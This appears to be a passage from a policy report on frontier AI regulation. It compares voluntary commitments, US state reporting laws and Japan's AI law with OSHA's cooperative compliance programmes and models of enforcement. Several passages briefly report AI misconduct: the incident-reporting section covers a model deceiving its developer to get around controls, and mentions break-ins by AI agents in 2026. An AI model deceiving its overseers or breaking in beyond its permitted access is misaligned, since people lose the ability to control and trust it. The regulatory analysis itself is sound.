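The signatories disagree about whether voluntary commitments are enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

In November Amodei went further and proposed a law for frontier developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

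People who make this charge usually mean that large companies ask for rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't. Anthropic could certainly afford to comply with these rules, while the same expense could seriously hurt a start-up. A company that helps write the law may also get a definition of "safe" that matches its own practice. Sacks could be right about this danger even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule proposed only out of concern for safety can still protect incumbents.

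However, the details of the plan are evidence against the charge. The waiting period would hurt the developers with the strongest models most, including Anthropic, and would give their rivals time to catch up. It would also be odd for a company that mainly wants an easier life to request on-site evaluators and a government power to stop training. Few start-ups would ever be subject to the law if it covered only developers training the most capable models, but Sacks would have a much better case if Congress set the threshold too low.

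He is less worried about the accord, although its signatories choose their own auditors, set their own internal standards and negotiated their own deadlines. The accord doesn't keep new companies out of the market, so it isn't the kind of capture Sacks probably has in mind. But regulatory capture also occurs when officials stop checking the companies they are supposed to supervise, and the accord is more exposed to that than Amodei's proposal would be because it has no independent inspectors.

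## AI reporting laws with small fines or none

Unlike the voluntary White House accord, laws in three US states require AI developers to report on safety. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three carry fines too small to matter much to a large developer, and Japan's 2025 AI law has none. These laws are mandatory, like the DSA, but they are a good test of whether a duty to report changes a company's conduct when the penalty is negligible or absent.

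### What the four laws require

The state laws cover companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have heavier duties. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects it from theft and handles incidents. The developer must then follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

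The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same documents and adds registration. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit.

Under Article 7 of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025, translated by Japanese Law Translation), businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give guidance and advice based on its findings.

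| | California | New York | Illinois | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Framework, report with each new model, quarterly risk summary | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, plus yearly registration; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | None |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |
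| Power to ask for more | None in the act itself | New reporting duties by regulation | Redacted audit report on request | Requests for cooperation, without penalty |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states has 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police.

The fines apply only to large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents, but the state laws set no fine for failing to do so. For such a company, the American laws work much like the Japanese one.

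None of the states gave its regulator a tool like the EU AI Office's information request. New York comes closest. Its Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department can add reporting duties, such as follow-up information after an incident. But a regulation would normally apply to every developer, so it is poorly suited to questioning a single careless one. State attorneys general can also investigate companies under other laws.

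New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the reporting system. That should help their regulators avoid the staff shortage that limits the AI Office, although they still have to find people who can assess what developers submit.

### A fine of eight minutes' revenue

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01 per cent, while the EU AI Act would allow a fine of $300 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

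The state fines apply to each violation, so they can add up. A developer that sent New York none of its four quarterly summaries could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $10 million in all. California's maximum for the same failure would be $4 million. Failing to register in New York or Illinois costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees. By comparison, the European Commission's penalty for Qualcomm was €580,000 a day.

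Lawmakers had considered larger fines. After opposition to SB 53, its drafters dropped an audit requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor had pushed for lower penalties and called the resulting stakes "modest". A $10 million fine would still have been only 0.1 per cent of $10 billion.

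No good public estimate exists of what compliance costs a frontier developer in dollars. The most useful assessment is Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three statutes and concludes that a company already set up for California and New York would need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois duties. It treats the audit as a significant new obligation but doesn't estimate its cost. The conclusion is probably fair, since a law firm that advises developers has little reason to play down the work.

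The fines are probably large enough to get documents filed, because they accumulate. Suppose a developer employs five people at $400,000 each to prepare its state reports. It would spend $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for a first violation, so a single fine would cost less than filing. Ignoring every duty, however, would cost far more than $2 million.

The fines are too small to affect when a developer releases a model. For a hypothetical product with €1 billion in annual revenue, a week's delay costs between €2 million, counting only lost profit, and €19 million, counting all lost revenue. A developer that broke its framework to launch a week early could owe $1 million in each of the three states and might still gain more than it paid.

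### Filing everything and changing nothing

A reporting law has become mere paperwork when a company files everything on time but makes the same safety decisions it would have made anyway. Filing rates can't reveal this, because a company can file everything whether or not the law affects its decisions. A researcher would have to look for decisions that the law changed, such as adding a test, holding back a release or keeping a safeguard after it became expensive.

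The frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed what developers do. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but complained that some of them gave inconsistent or insufficient information. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for the Californian law, but it had been publishing its own safety policy since 2023.

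Revisions should be more informative, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone can then compare versions and see whether the developer tightened its thresholds, or loosened them just before a model would have crossed one. The developer may also find it harder to justify a change publicly if the real reason was a rival's launch.

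The incident reports are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the states' summaries. California's annual summaries begin on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

Developers may report very few incidents even if they are honest, because the laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, meaning harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

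The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 are not known to have hurt anyone, so the developers would probably have had to report them only if an agent had used deception. California's drafters narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee. This spares developers from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes many near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone is injured.

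In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published a specific commitment. But if ambiguous wording is a good defence, developers have a reason to write vaguer frameworks in future. New York tries to prevent this by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail", which California's law does not.

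### Auditors in Illinois

The Illinois audit is the part of these laws most likely to reveal bad behavior by a company whose filings look good. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each large developer every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets and security.

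Illinois also protects the auditor's independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience. A shortage could help auditors resist pressure, since a dissatisfied developer would have few alternatives.

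As under the White House accord, the auditor will partly check whether a company follows its own rules, so a company that fully follows a weak framework would pass.

### Japan asks about Grok

Japan has used its approach against at least one AI company. In January 2026, several governments were investigating X's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make fake sexual images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements, and officials sent written questions, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

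On Friday 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not responded and that the government would examine all options, including legal measures (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). Bernama reported that one option was formal guidance under the AI law. Yet two days earlier, xAI had announced limits on editing images of real people, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

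So the company had changed its product without answering the Japanese government. Japan's inquiry may have contributed to the change, but so may the investigations by other governments, some of which could impose fines. No final outcome of the Japanese inquiry appears to be public. A request without a penalty works best on a company that expects to need the ministry's goodwill later, and X probably needs it less than a Japanese electronics firm does.

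California moved just as quickly. Its attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026). No public evidence connects the letter to the state's new reporting law, SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk and would be poorly suited to fake images.

Japan's government seems to want a faster tool. It plans to run its Article 16 studies "in a more agile manner" and keep reviewing the AI law, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). It also plans to expand its AI Safety Institute so that the institute can evaluate advanced models. The plan doesn't promise fines, but the government could use its own test results to press a company on a specific fault, even if the company ignored its letters.

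### When a small fine makes conduct worse

A small fine can lead to more violations than no fine. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, while there was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine near the end of the study, lateness stayed high.

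Gneezy and Rustichini considered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would punish lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3.

Both could apply to AI developers. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked an unpredictable reaction from staff, customers and politicians. In California the fine is now at most $1 million, and an executive who once thought of the policy as a promise may start to think of breaking it as an expense.

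The comparison has limits. Parents paid the fine quietly with their monthly bill, but a developer would have to face a lawsuit from the state's attorney general, and the unpredictable reaction would still follow. Companies were also calculating costs long before these laws, so a fine would remove less guilt. The second explanation seems more worrying for AI, because every developer can see from a low maximum fine how little the state can do.

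Reducing fines for companies that help expose their own misconduct creates a related danger. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) model a company that profits from harmful conduct until the authorities detect it. The authorities offer a smaller fine if the company adopts a compliance programme that makes detection more likely. The programme shortens the misconduct, but the smaller fine makes misconduct more profitable in each period, so the company engages in more of it until it is caught.

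In the numerical example, the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the misconduct in each period. A company can raise this chance to 60 per cent and receive a 40 per cent discount on its fine. The table gives the total expected harm in the model's own units.

| Full fine as a share of the profit from misconduct | No programme | Voluntary programme with discount | Compulsory programme, no discount |
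|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| One-sixth | 15.6 | 15.6 (the company declines) | 11.2 |

The discount does harm when fines are fairly high, because it takes more off them. When fines are low, it helps a little or the company ignores it. Discounts for self-reporting follow a similar pattern. A 90 per cent discount raises the expected harm from 7.9 to 11.6 with the highest fine, but reduces it slightly with the lowest. Compulsory programmes do better than voluntary ones at every level.

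This argument supports the state laws' approach, which makes reporting compulsory and offers no set discount for it. Their fines are also so low that adding a discount would probably change little. The argument applies more directly to the EU, where fines can be large and the Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. But the model behind the argument assumes that a company knowingly profits from misconduct and chooses how much of it to engage in. A developer that fails to notice a dangerous ability in its AI system isn't making that choice, and leniency might persuade it to report the mistake sooner. The model's numbers are also only illustrative, so a regulator can't use them to work out how large a discount is safe.

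### Courts, investors and staff

Defenders of the reporting laws can reply that the fine is only a small part of the pressure. Once a developer has published a framework, it breaks the law if it violates the framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A developer sued by a state over a safety promise could lose customers even if the fine were trivial.

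Investor lawsuits may cost companies more than state fines. If a company sells shares to the public, a false statement about its safety controls can lead to claims under securities law, and damages can far exceed $1 million. Investors would have to show that the statement mattered and that they lost money because of it. The New York and Illinois acts themselves rule out private lawsuits. California's act doesn't expressly bar them but leaves the fines to the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini.

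Staff are the most promising enforcers because they know what the company did. California's law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks from retaliation if they report a violation or a specific catastrophic danger to the authorities. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act's own text has none.

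These protections could change conduct in a way that a $1 million fine can't, by making it risky for managers to ignore a written warning from their own safety team. Their effect still depends on what the company promised in its framework. An employee can report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but would find it much harder to show a violation if the company had promised only to consider testing.

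### Reports that protect the company

More reporting can also leave a regulator knowing less. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how this can happen with the reports that banks file on suspected money laundering. A bank can be fined for failing to report a criminal's transaction but pays almost nothing for reporting an innocent one. As fines rise, banks report transactions they find less suspicious, until investigators can't pick out the serious cases. Takáts found US evidence consistent with this model and suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

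By that reasoning, small fines have an advantage, since an AI developer has little reason to file large numbers of unnecessary reports to avoid a $1 million penalty. The narrow definition of an incident should also limit the number of reports. Defensive writing is more likely in the quarterly summaries and the frameworks, where company lawyers can add pages of general warnings without revealing anything useful to a regulator or a plaintiff.

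New York's power to add reporting duties could make this worse if each new worry leads to another form. The office could limit the problem by asking about decisions instead of risks in general. For example, it could require a developer to report the most serious concern its safety staff raised that quarter, what the company did about it, and who decided. The answer could fit on a page, and an employee could recognise a false answer much more easily than a vague one.

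## US workplace safety: join a programme or be inspected

In the 1990s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules, offered thousands of American employers lighter scrutiny if they promised to do more than the law required. Most accepted, but business groups persuaded a court to strike the national programme down. The programme is the closest older parallel to the EU's treatment of Code signatories, though OSHA's threat of inspection was much more definite. The state reporting laws don't offer AI developers a similar exchange.

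### Maine 200

In 1990 Maine's rate of workplace injury and illness was 63 per cent above the national rate, according to *Maine Top 200* (Russ Linden & Associates, 1997), a consultancy's case study that draws partly on OSHA's figures. Yet OSHA had given its Maine office a "gold medal" for finding the most violations and imposing the most fines. A full inspection of a large employer kept six to nine inspectors on site for three months or more. When inspectors returned years later, they saw little if any improvement.

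In 1993 the office picked the 200 employers with the most serious injuries and let them choose between joining a programme and facing frequent, rigorous inspections. Members had to inspect their own workplaces, write a plan within 30 days to deal with the hazards, remove them within 12 months and report every quarter. OSHA would not fine members for violations they made an honest effort to fix. All but two of the employers joined.

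In the first two years, workers at the member companies found about 180,000 hazards, and the companies fixed 70 per cent of them. Employees at the paper company Bowater discovered that OSHA had pointed out many of the same problems in an earlier inspection. The company had never fixed them, or they had come back, so it seems to have treated the earlier inspection as a routine expense.

OSHA made 447 follow-up inspections of companies in the programme and found only three that had failed to carry out their plans. Compliance may have been that good, or the inspectors, whose new role was partly to coach the companies, may have become lenient. They did penalise at least one company that broke its commitments.

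Claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, fell by 47.3 per cent at the member companies and by 27 per cent across all Maine employers. The statewide figure includes the members, so the gap between them and other employers was probably wider. The members accounted for 45 per cent of the state's injuries. If they had the same share of claims at the start, claims at all other employers fell by only about 10 per cent.

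However, a before-and-after comparison of the worst performers exaggerates a programme's effect. An employer can have a terrible year because its workplace is dangerous, because it was unlucky, or both. The bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so a group of employers chosen for their bad records will tend to improve even if nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean. The business professor David Levine told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) that injury rates usually fall soon after a spike. Gray and Scholz also found, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, that injury rates tend to correct themselves over a few years.

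Maine 200 was partly protected from this problem because the office chose employers by their number of injuries, which favoured large companies. Members had almost 670 employees on average, and luck matters less in companies of that size. The programme probably prevented injuries, but nobody seems to have evaluated it independently, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OSHA later told employers that the injury rate had fallen from 11.2 to 7.6 among the first hundred companies to "graduate" from the programme. This is weaker evidence because it leaves out companies that were still struggling to meet the programme's criteria for graduating.

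### The national programme

In November 1997 OSHA extended the idea to every state where it enforced the law itself, under the name Cooperative Compliance Program. It had surveyed about 80,000 employers on their injuries in 1996. A workplace would go on a "primary inspection list" if, for every 100 full-time workers, it had at least 7.0 injuries and illnesses that led to lost or restricted workdays (OSHA, 1997). The national average was 3.6. About 12,500 workplaces met the threshold, according to *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit ruling that later ended the programme.

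OSHA made no offer to about 500 employers with the worst records. It wrote to the rest in December 1997, saying it had selected them for a full inspection and that they had until 30 January 1998 to join the programme instead. Joining moved them to a list with a lower chance of inspection.

| Employer | List | Chance of inspection under the programme by the end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst records, no offer | Primary | Certain |
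| Declines the offer | Primary | Certain |
| Joins | Secondary | At most 30 per cent |
| Joins, has 100 or fewer workers and uses a state safety consultant | Tertiary | At most 10 per cent |

OSHA would still visit any workplace after a death or a complaint. Members could leave at any time, but would then go back on the primary list.

In return, a member had to run a comprehensive safety and health programme, which included inspecting its site regularly, investigating near misses and letting workers report dangers without fear of reprisal. These duties went beyond the law, as a member also had to address hazards that no OSHA rule covered and generally follow voluntary standards, industry practice and its suppliers' safety recommendations.

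OSHA's *Cooperative Compliance Program Data Base* lists about 12,000 employers as invited, and its *Job Safety & Health Quarterly* (1998) reports that more than 10,000 signed up. In the joining rule, *S* (the friction avoided) was large and easy to estimate, because employers knew that joining would cut their chance of inspection by at least 70 per cent. By contrast, the European Commission has told AI developers only that non-signatories "may" get more questions. *P* (the saving in expected fines) also gave employers a reason to join, since OSHA promised members lower penalties if it did inspect them, so the take-up doesn't show how many would have joined only to avoid inspection.

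Signing was also easy. Members had to send OSHA their injury figures once a year, but they didn't have to submit a written safety programme or reach any particular injury rate. Some may have signed just to get off the list. OSHA planned to compare members with non-members for five years, which might have shown whether this happened, but the court suspended the programme in February 1998, before the first inspections of members were due. The national programme therefore provides good evidence about whether employers would join, but almost none about how they behaved afterwards.

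Even that comparison would have needed care, because some workplaces reach the threshold in a single year through bad luck. A factory with 60 full-time workers reached it with five injuries of the relevant kind, while an average factory of that size had about two. If injuries occur independently at random, about 7 per cent of factories of that size with average risk would have five or more in a given year. Their rates would probably fall the next year whether or not they joined the programme.

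The threat also depended on most employers accepting the offer. OSHA's head, Charles Jeffress, said he wanted "the impact of 12,000 visits while conducting fewer than 3,500 inspections", as *Cooperative compliance program deemed success* (1998) reported. If all 12,000 employers had refused, OSHA could not have inspected them all on time. A handful of frontier AI developers could organise a joint refusal more easily than thousands of scattered employers, but an AI regulator would also need far fewer inspectors to inspect them all.

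### Why the court treated the offer as a rule

The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups challenged the programme in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. They argued that OSHA should have consulted the public first, and that the inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In April 1999 the court struck down the programme by two votes to one.

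The appeals court first considered which court should hear the case. It could directly review an OSHA "standard", which requires employers to adopt safe practices, but a challenge to an OSHA "regulation", such as a rule on reporting injuries, had to start in a lower court. OSHA argued that its directive couldn't be a standard because joining the programme was voluntary and employers wouldn't be penalised for declining.

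Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, looked at the directive's practical effect instead. The Chamber said that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine, and OSHA didn't deny it. The directive listed "leverage" of OSHA's limited resources among its aims, and Ginsburg concluded that this leverage came entirely from the power to inspect. He called the programme's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". The majority treated the directive as a standard because it in effect made employers adopt new safety measures or face certain inspection.

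The Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. OSHA admitted that its directive was a rule but claimed two exceptions.

One exception covers procedural rules, which govern how an agency deals with people without changing what they have to do. The court said OSHA could have credibly claimed this exception if the programme had only let employers inspect themselves in place of an equivalent OSHA inspection. But members had to do more than the law required, so the programme changed their duties. OSHA also argued that a rule without legal force must be procedural, because a rule with legal force is substantive. The court rejected this reasoning because, even if all rules with legal force are substantive, some rules without it could be too.

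The other exception covers general statements of policy, in which an agency describes what it intends to do but stays free to decide each case. OSHA had already decided to inspect every employer that declined to join, and it admitted in its brief that field inspectors had no discretion. The court therefore rejected this exception as well.

The dissenting judge, Laurence Silberman, agreed with the majority on the merits. But he thought that the directive was a regulation, because it wasn't aimed at a particular hazard, and that the business groups should have gone to the lower court first.

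The majority left OSHA free to reissue the programme after consulting the public. Because it had already ruled for the business groups, it did not decide whether the inspections would have violated the Fourth Amendment, or whether a programme adopted through the proper procedure would survive other challenges.

### What a US agency could still offer AI developers

No US agency has a general power to inspect frontier AI developers as OSHA inspects factories. If Congress created one, the ruling would matter once the agency tried to reward voluntary safety commitments. Suppose the agency announced that it would inspect every developer that hadn't joined the White House accord, and cut inspections of members by 70 per cent. The accord asks for outside auditors and board committees that federal law doesn't require, so the offer would closely resemble OSHA's, and the agency would probably have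 to consult the public before making it. EU courts would be more likely to ask whether each burdensome request was necessary for an investigation.

The agency would still have several lawful options:

- It could propose the offer as a rule, answer the comments and then adopt it. This takes longer, but the agency could then make a firm promise. OSHA (2000) notes that a 1984 amendment to its regulations let it exempt employers from inspection if they met certain requirements.
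- It could ask members for nothing beyond existing law. For example, a developer could hire an outside auditor to check its legal duties in place of an equivalent government inspection. This would work only if the law already contained duties worth checking.
- It could treat a developer's commitments as one factor among several and decide each case on its facts.
- It could target inspections by measured risk and make no offer at all.

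OSHA tried the last two after the court suspended its programme. According to the FDA's *Maine Top 200*, a version of the case study with a later account of OSHA's policies, OSHA made new partnership agreements whose guidelines expressly let it approve or reject any proposal. Partners could get help with training, inspections that focused on the most serious hazards, and lower penalties for good faith. Separately, OSHA began inspecting more than 2,200 workplaces with injury rates above 16.0, without offering them a way to avoid inspection.

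Employers could escape this kind of targeting by reducing workplace injuries, which is closer to what the public wants than joining a programme. They could also escape it by under-reporting injuries, because OSHA used figures that employers supplied. An AI agency that targeted developers by how many incidents they reported would have the same problem, so it would do better to use its own tests.

A discretionary offer gives developers less reason to join, because they can plan around a promise of 70 per cent fewer inspections but can rely much less on a promise that the agency will consider their efforts. OSHA's offer was attractive because it was certain and included published numbers, but those same features persuaded the court that it was a binding rule. A US agency that wants to scrutinise participants much less than other companies should therefore consult the public first, despite the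 delay. Consultation would also let smaller developers and critics object to terms that suited only the largest companies.

Warning letters are a much milder tool. OSHA has sent them to workplaces with high injury rates, explaining how to get help from state safety consultants. Abt Global (2024), in an evaluation for the Department of Labor, found preliminary evidence that the letters led more employers to ask for a consultation. This doesn't show that the letters prevented injuries, but they cost almost nothing and don't require employers to join a programme.

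### Evidence that inspections reduce injuries

The threat of inspection got employers to sign up, but it would be a poor safety tool if inspections achieved nothing. The best evidence on whether inspections work comes from California, where the state's own safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In a study in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They paired workplaces from the same industry and region and matched them as closely as they could on size.

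Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effects could be as small as about 2 per cent for injuries and 8 per cent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival. According to Levine, the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

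Random selection largely removes the problem with the Maine figures, because the agency didn't choose these workplaces for having had a bad year. But a Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence "moderate", because the researchers didn't know the exact pool the agency had drawn from and had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which visits to make.

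The researchers measured injuries through workers' compensation claims because inspectors often find that an employer's own injury log is incomplete and make the employer record more. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection, or fall when inspections are rarer, even if safety hasn't changed. This casts doubt on one of the successes described in *Maine Top 200*, which reports that OSHA made 43 per cent fewer inspections in 1996 than in 1994 while reported injuries and illnesses fell by 3 per cent. Workplaces may have become safer, or employers may have kept worse records because fewer inspectors came. Penalties also fell by 47 per cent between 1994 and 1995, according to Public Citizen's *Report Detailing OSHA Enforcement Actions from 1972 Through 1998*. Public Citizen is a consumer group that favours strict enforcement, but after a fall that large it is reasonable to ask whether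 OSHA's turn towards partnership had made it too lenient.

The California result can be used to estimate roughly what OSHA gave up by promising members fewer inspections. If each inspection cuts injuries by 9.4 per cent, then inspecting 30 members out of 100 instead of all 100 gives up a reduction of about 6.6 per cent across the group, which the members' own safety programmes would have to at least match. But OSHA said it could inspect only about 3,300 workplaces under the plan it adopted after the suspension, roughly a quarter of the original list, so the promise gave up few inspections that OSHA could actually have done.

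Levine warned that the study didn't measure how the threat of an inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit, which OSHA's programme relied on. The study also can't separate the burden of an inspection from its legal consequences. California's inspectors could issue citations and fines, and they also pointed out hazards that employers might have missed. Gray and Scholz estimated that 10 per cent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 per cent, but that figure doesn't isolate the burden either. An AI regulator that could visit a developer and ask questions, but couldn't order changes or impose fines, should expect a smaller effect than California's inspectors achieved.

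## US pollution control: more inspections for repeat violators

US environmental regulators inspect factories with bad records more often than those with clean records, and usually fine the repeat violators more heavily. Economists have studied this practice since the 1980s because it may explain how a regulator with few inspectors and small fines can still get firms to comply. Data from California's randomised workplace inspections could not separate the effect of an inspection's burden from the effect of the fines and orders that followed. Pollution records come closer to separating them because they list inspections, formal notices and fines separately for thousands of plants.

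### Harrington's two groups

Regulators in the 1980s seemed to inspect firms rarely and fine them lightly, yet most firms appeared to comply. If firms complied only when compliance cost less than the expected fine, as Becker reasoned, many would have violated the rules. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that a firm may comply even when the fine is small, because a violation would change how the regulator treats it in future.

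Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out his model, which divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group:

- The regulator inspects each firm in the lenient group with probability *p*₁ per period. If it catches a firm violating, it moves the firm to the strict group.
- It inspects each firm in the strict group with a higher probability, *p*₂, and fines violators an amount *F*. A violator stays in the strict group.
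- If an inspection in the strict group finds a firm complying, the regulator returns the firm to the lenient group with probability *u*.

Compliance costs the firm *c* per period. The firm discounts the future, so a cost of 1 next period counts as only β today. In the simplest version, firms in the lenient group pay no fine.

Let *D* be the extra cost, now and later, of being in the strict group instead of the lenient one. A firm that violates in the strict group expects to pay *p*₂*F* and stays there. A firm that complies pays *c*, but it has a chance *p*₂*u* of passing an inspection and being released, which would save it *D* from the next period onwards. So it complies if

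*c* ≤ *p*₂*F* + β*p*₂*u* × *D*

At the break-even point, complying and violating cost the same, so *D* is the same as for a firm that always violates. That firm expects to pay *p*₂*F* per period in the strict group and nothing in the lenient one. The gap continues into the next period unless the regulator would have caught the firm in the lenient group and moved it anyway, which has probability *p*₁. Therefore

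*D* = *p*₂*F* + β(1 − *p*₁)*D*, or *D* = *p*₂*F* / (1 − β(1 − *p*₁))

Substituting this into the first condition gives the highest cost at which the firm complies in the strict group:

*c* ≤ *p*₂*F* × [1 + β*p*₂*u* / (1 − β(1 − *p*₁))]

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives a more general version that allows for a fine in both groups.

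Suppose the regulator inspects 10 per cent of lenient-group firms and 50 per cent of strict-group firms per period, releases half of those it finds complying, and fines strict-group violators 10. The discount factor is 0.9. The expected fine in the strict group is 5, and *D* is 5 divided by 0.19, or about 26.3. A complying firm has a one-in-four chance of release, worth 0.9 × 0.25 × 26.3, or about 5.9. It will therefore comply if doing so costs no more than about 10.9, which is more than twice the expected fine. Economists call the incentive beyond the expected fine "leverage".

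The firm still violates whenever it is in the lenient group, because nothing happens to it there until an inspector comes. Once caught, it complies until the regulator returns it to the lenient group. With these numbers, it spends about 71 per cent of its time in that group, so it complies only 29 per cent of the time.

Friesen points out that dividing firms into two groups offers no advantage to a regulator that wants full compliance. A firm that always complies would pay no fine in the strict group either, so the threat of moving there doesn't affect it. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a single failure could be catastrophic and safeguards that a developer maintains 29 per cent of the time aren't enough.

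### Scrutiny without a fine

In Harrington's model, if the fine is zero, a firm complies only when compliance costs it nothing. Inspectors still visit the strict group more often, but in the model a visit costs the firm nothing, so it has no reason to leave that group.

The result changes if strict scrutiny is itself a burden. Suppose it costs the firm *s* per period in staff time, delay and exposure, whether or not the firm complies. This is an original extension of Harrington's model, not a published result. *D* becomes *s* / (1 − β(1 − *p*₁)), and the firm complies in the strict group if

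*c* ≤ *s* × β*p*₂*u* / (1 − β(1 − *p*₁))

With the same numbers as before, compliance is worthwhile if it costs no more than about 1.18*s*. The table compares an expected fine of 5 per period with a scrutiny burden of 5 per period, for different chances of release.

| Chance of release after a clean inspection (*u*) | Highest cost at which the firm complies: expected fine of 5 | Highest cost at which the firm complies: no fine, scrutiny burden of 5 |
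|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 11.8 |

The fine is always more effective by exactly 5. A firm that complies avoids this period's fine and may escape future ones, but it still faces this period's scrutiny. Friction therefore gives a firm a reason to comply only if complying may lead the regulator to release it from scrutiny later, no matter how large the burden is.

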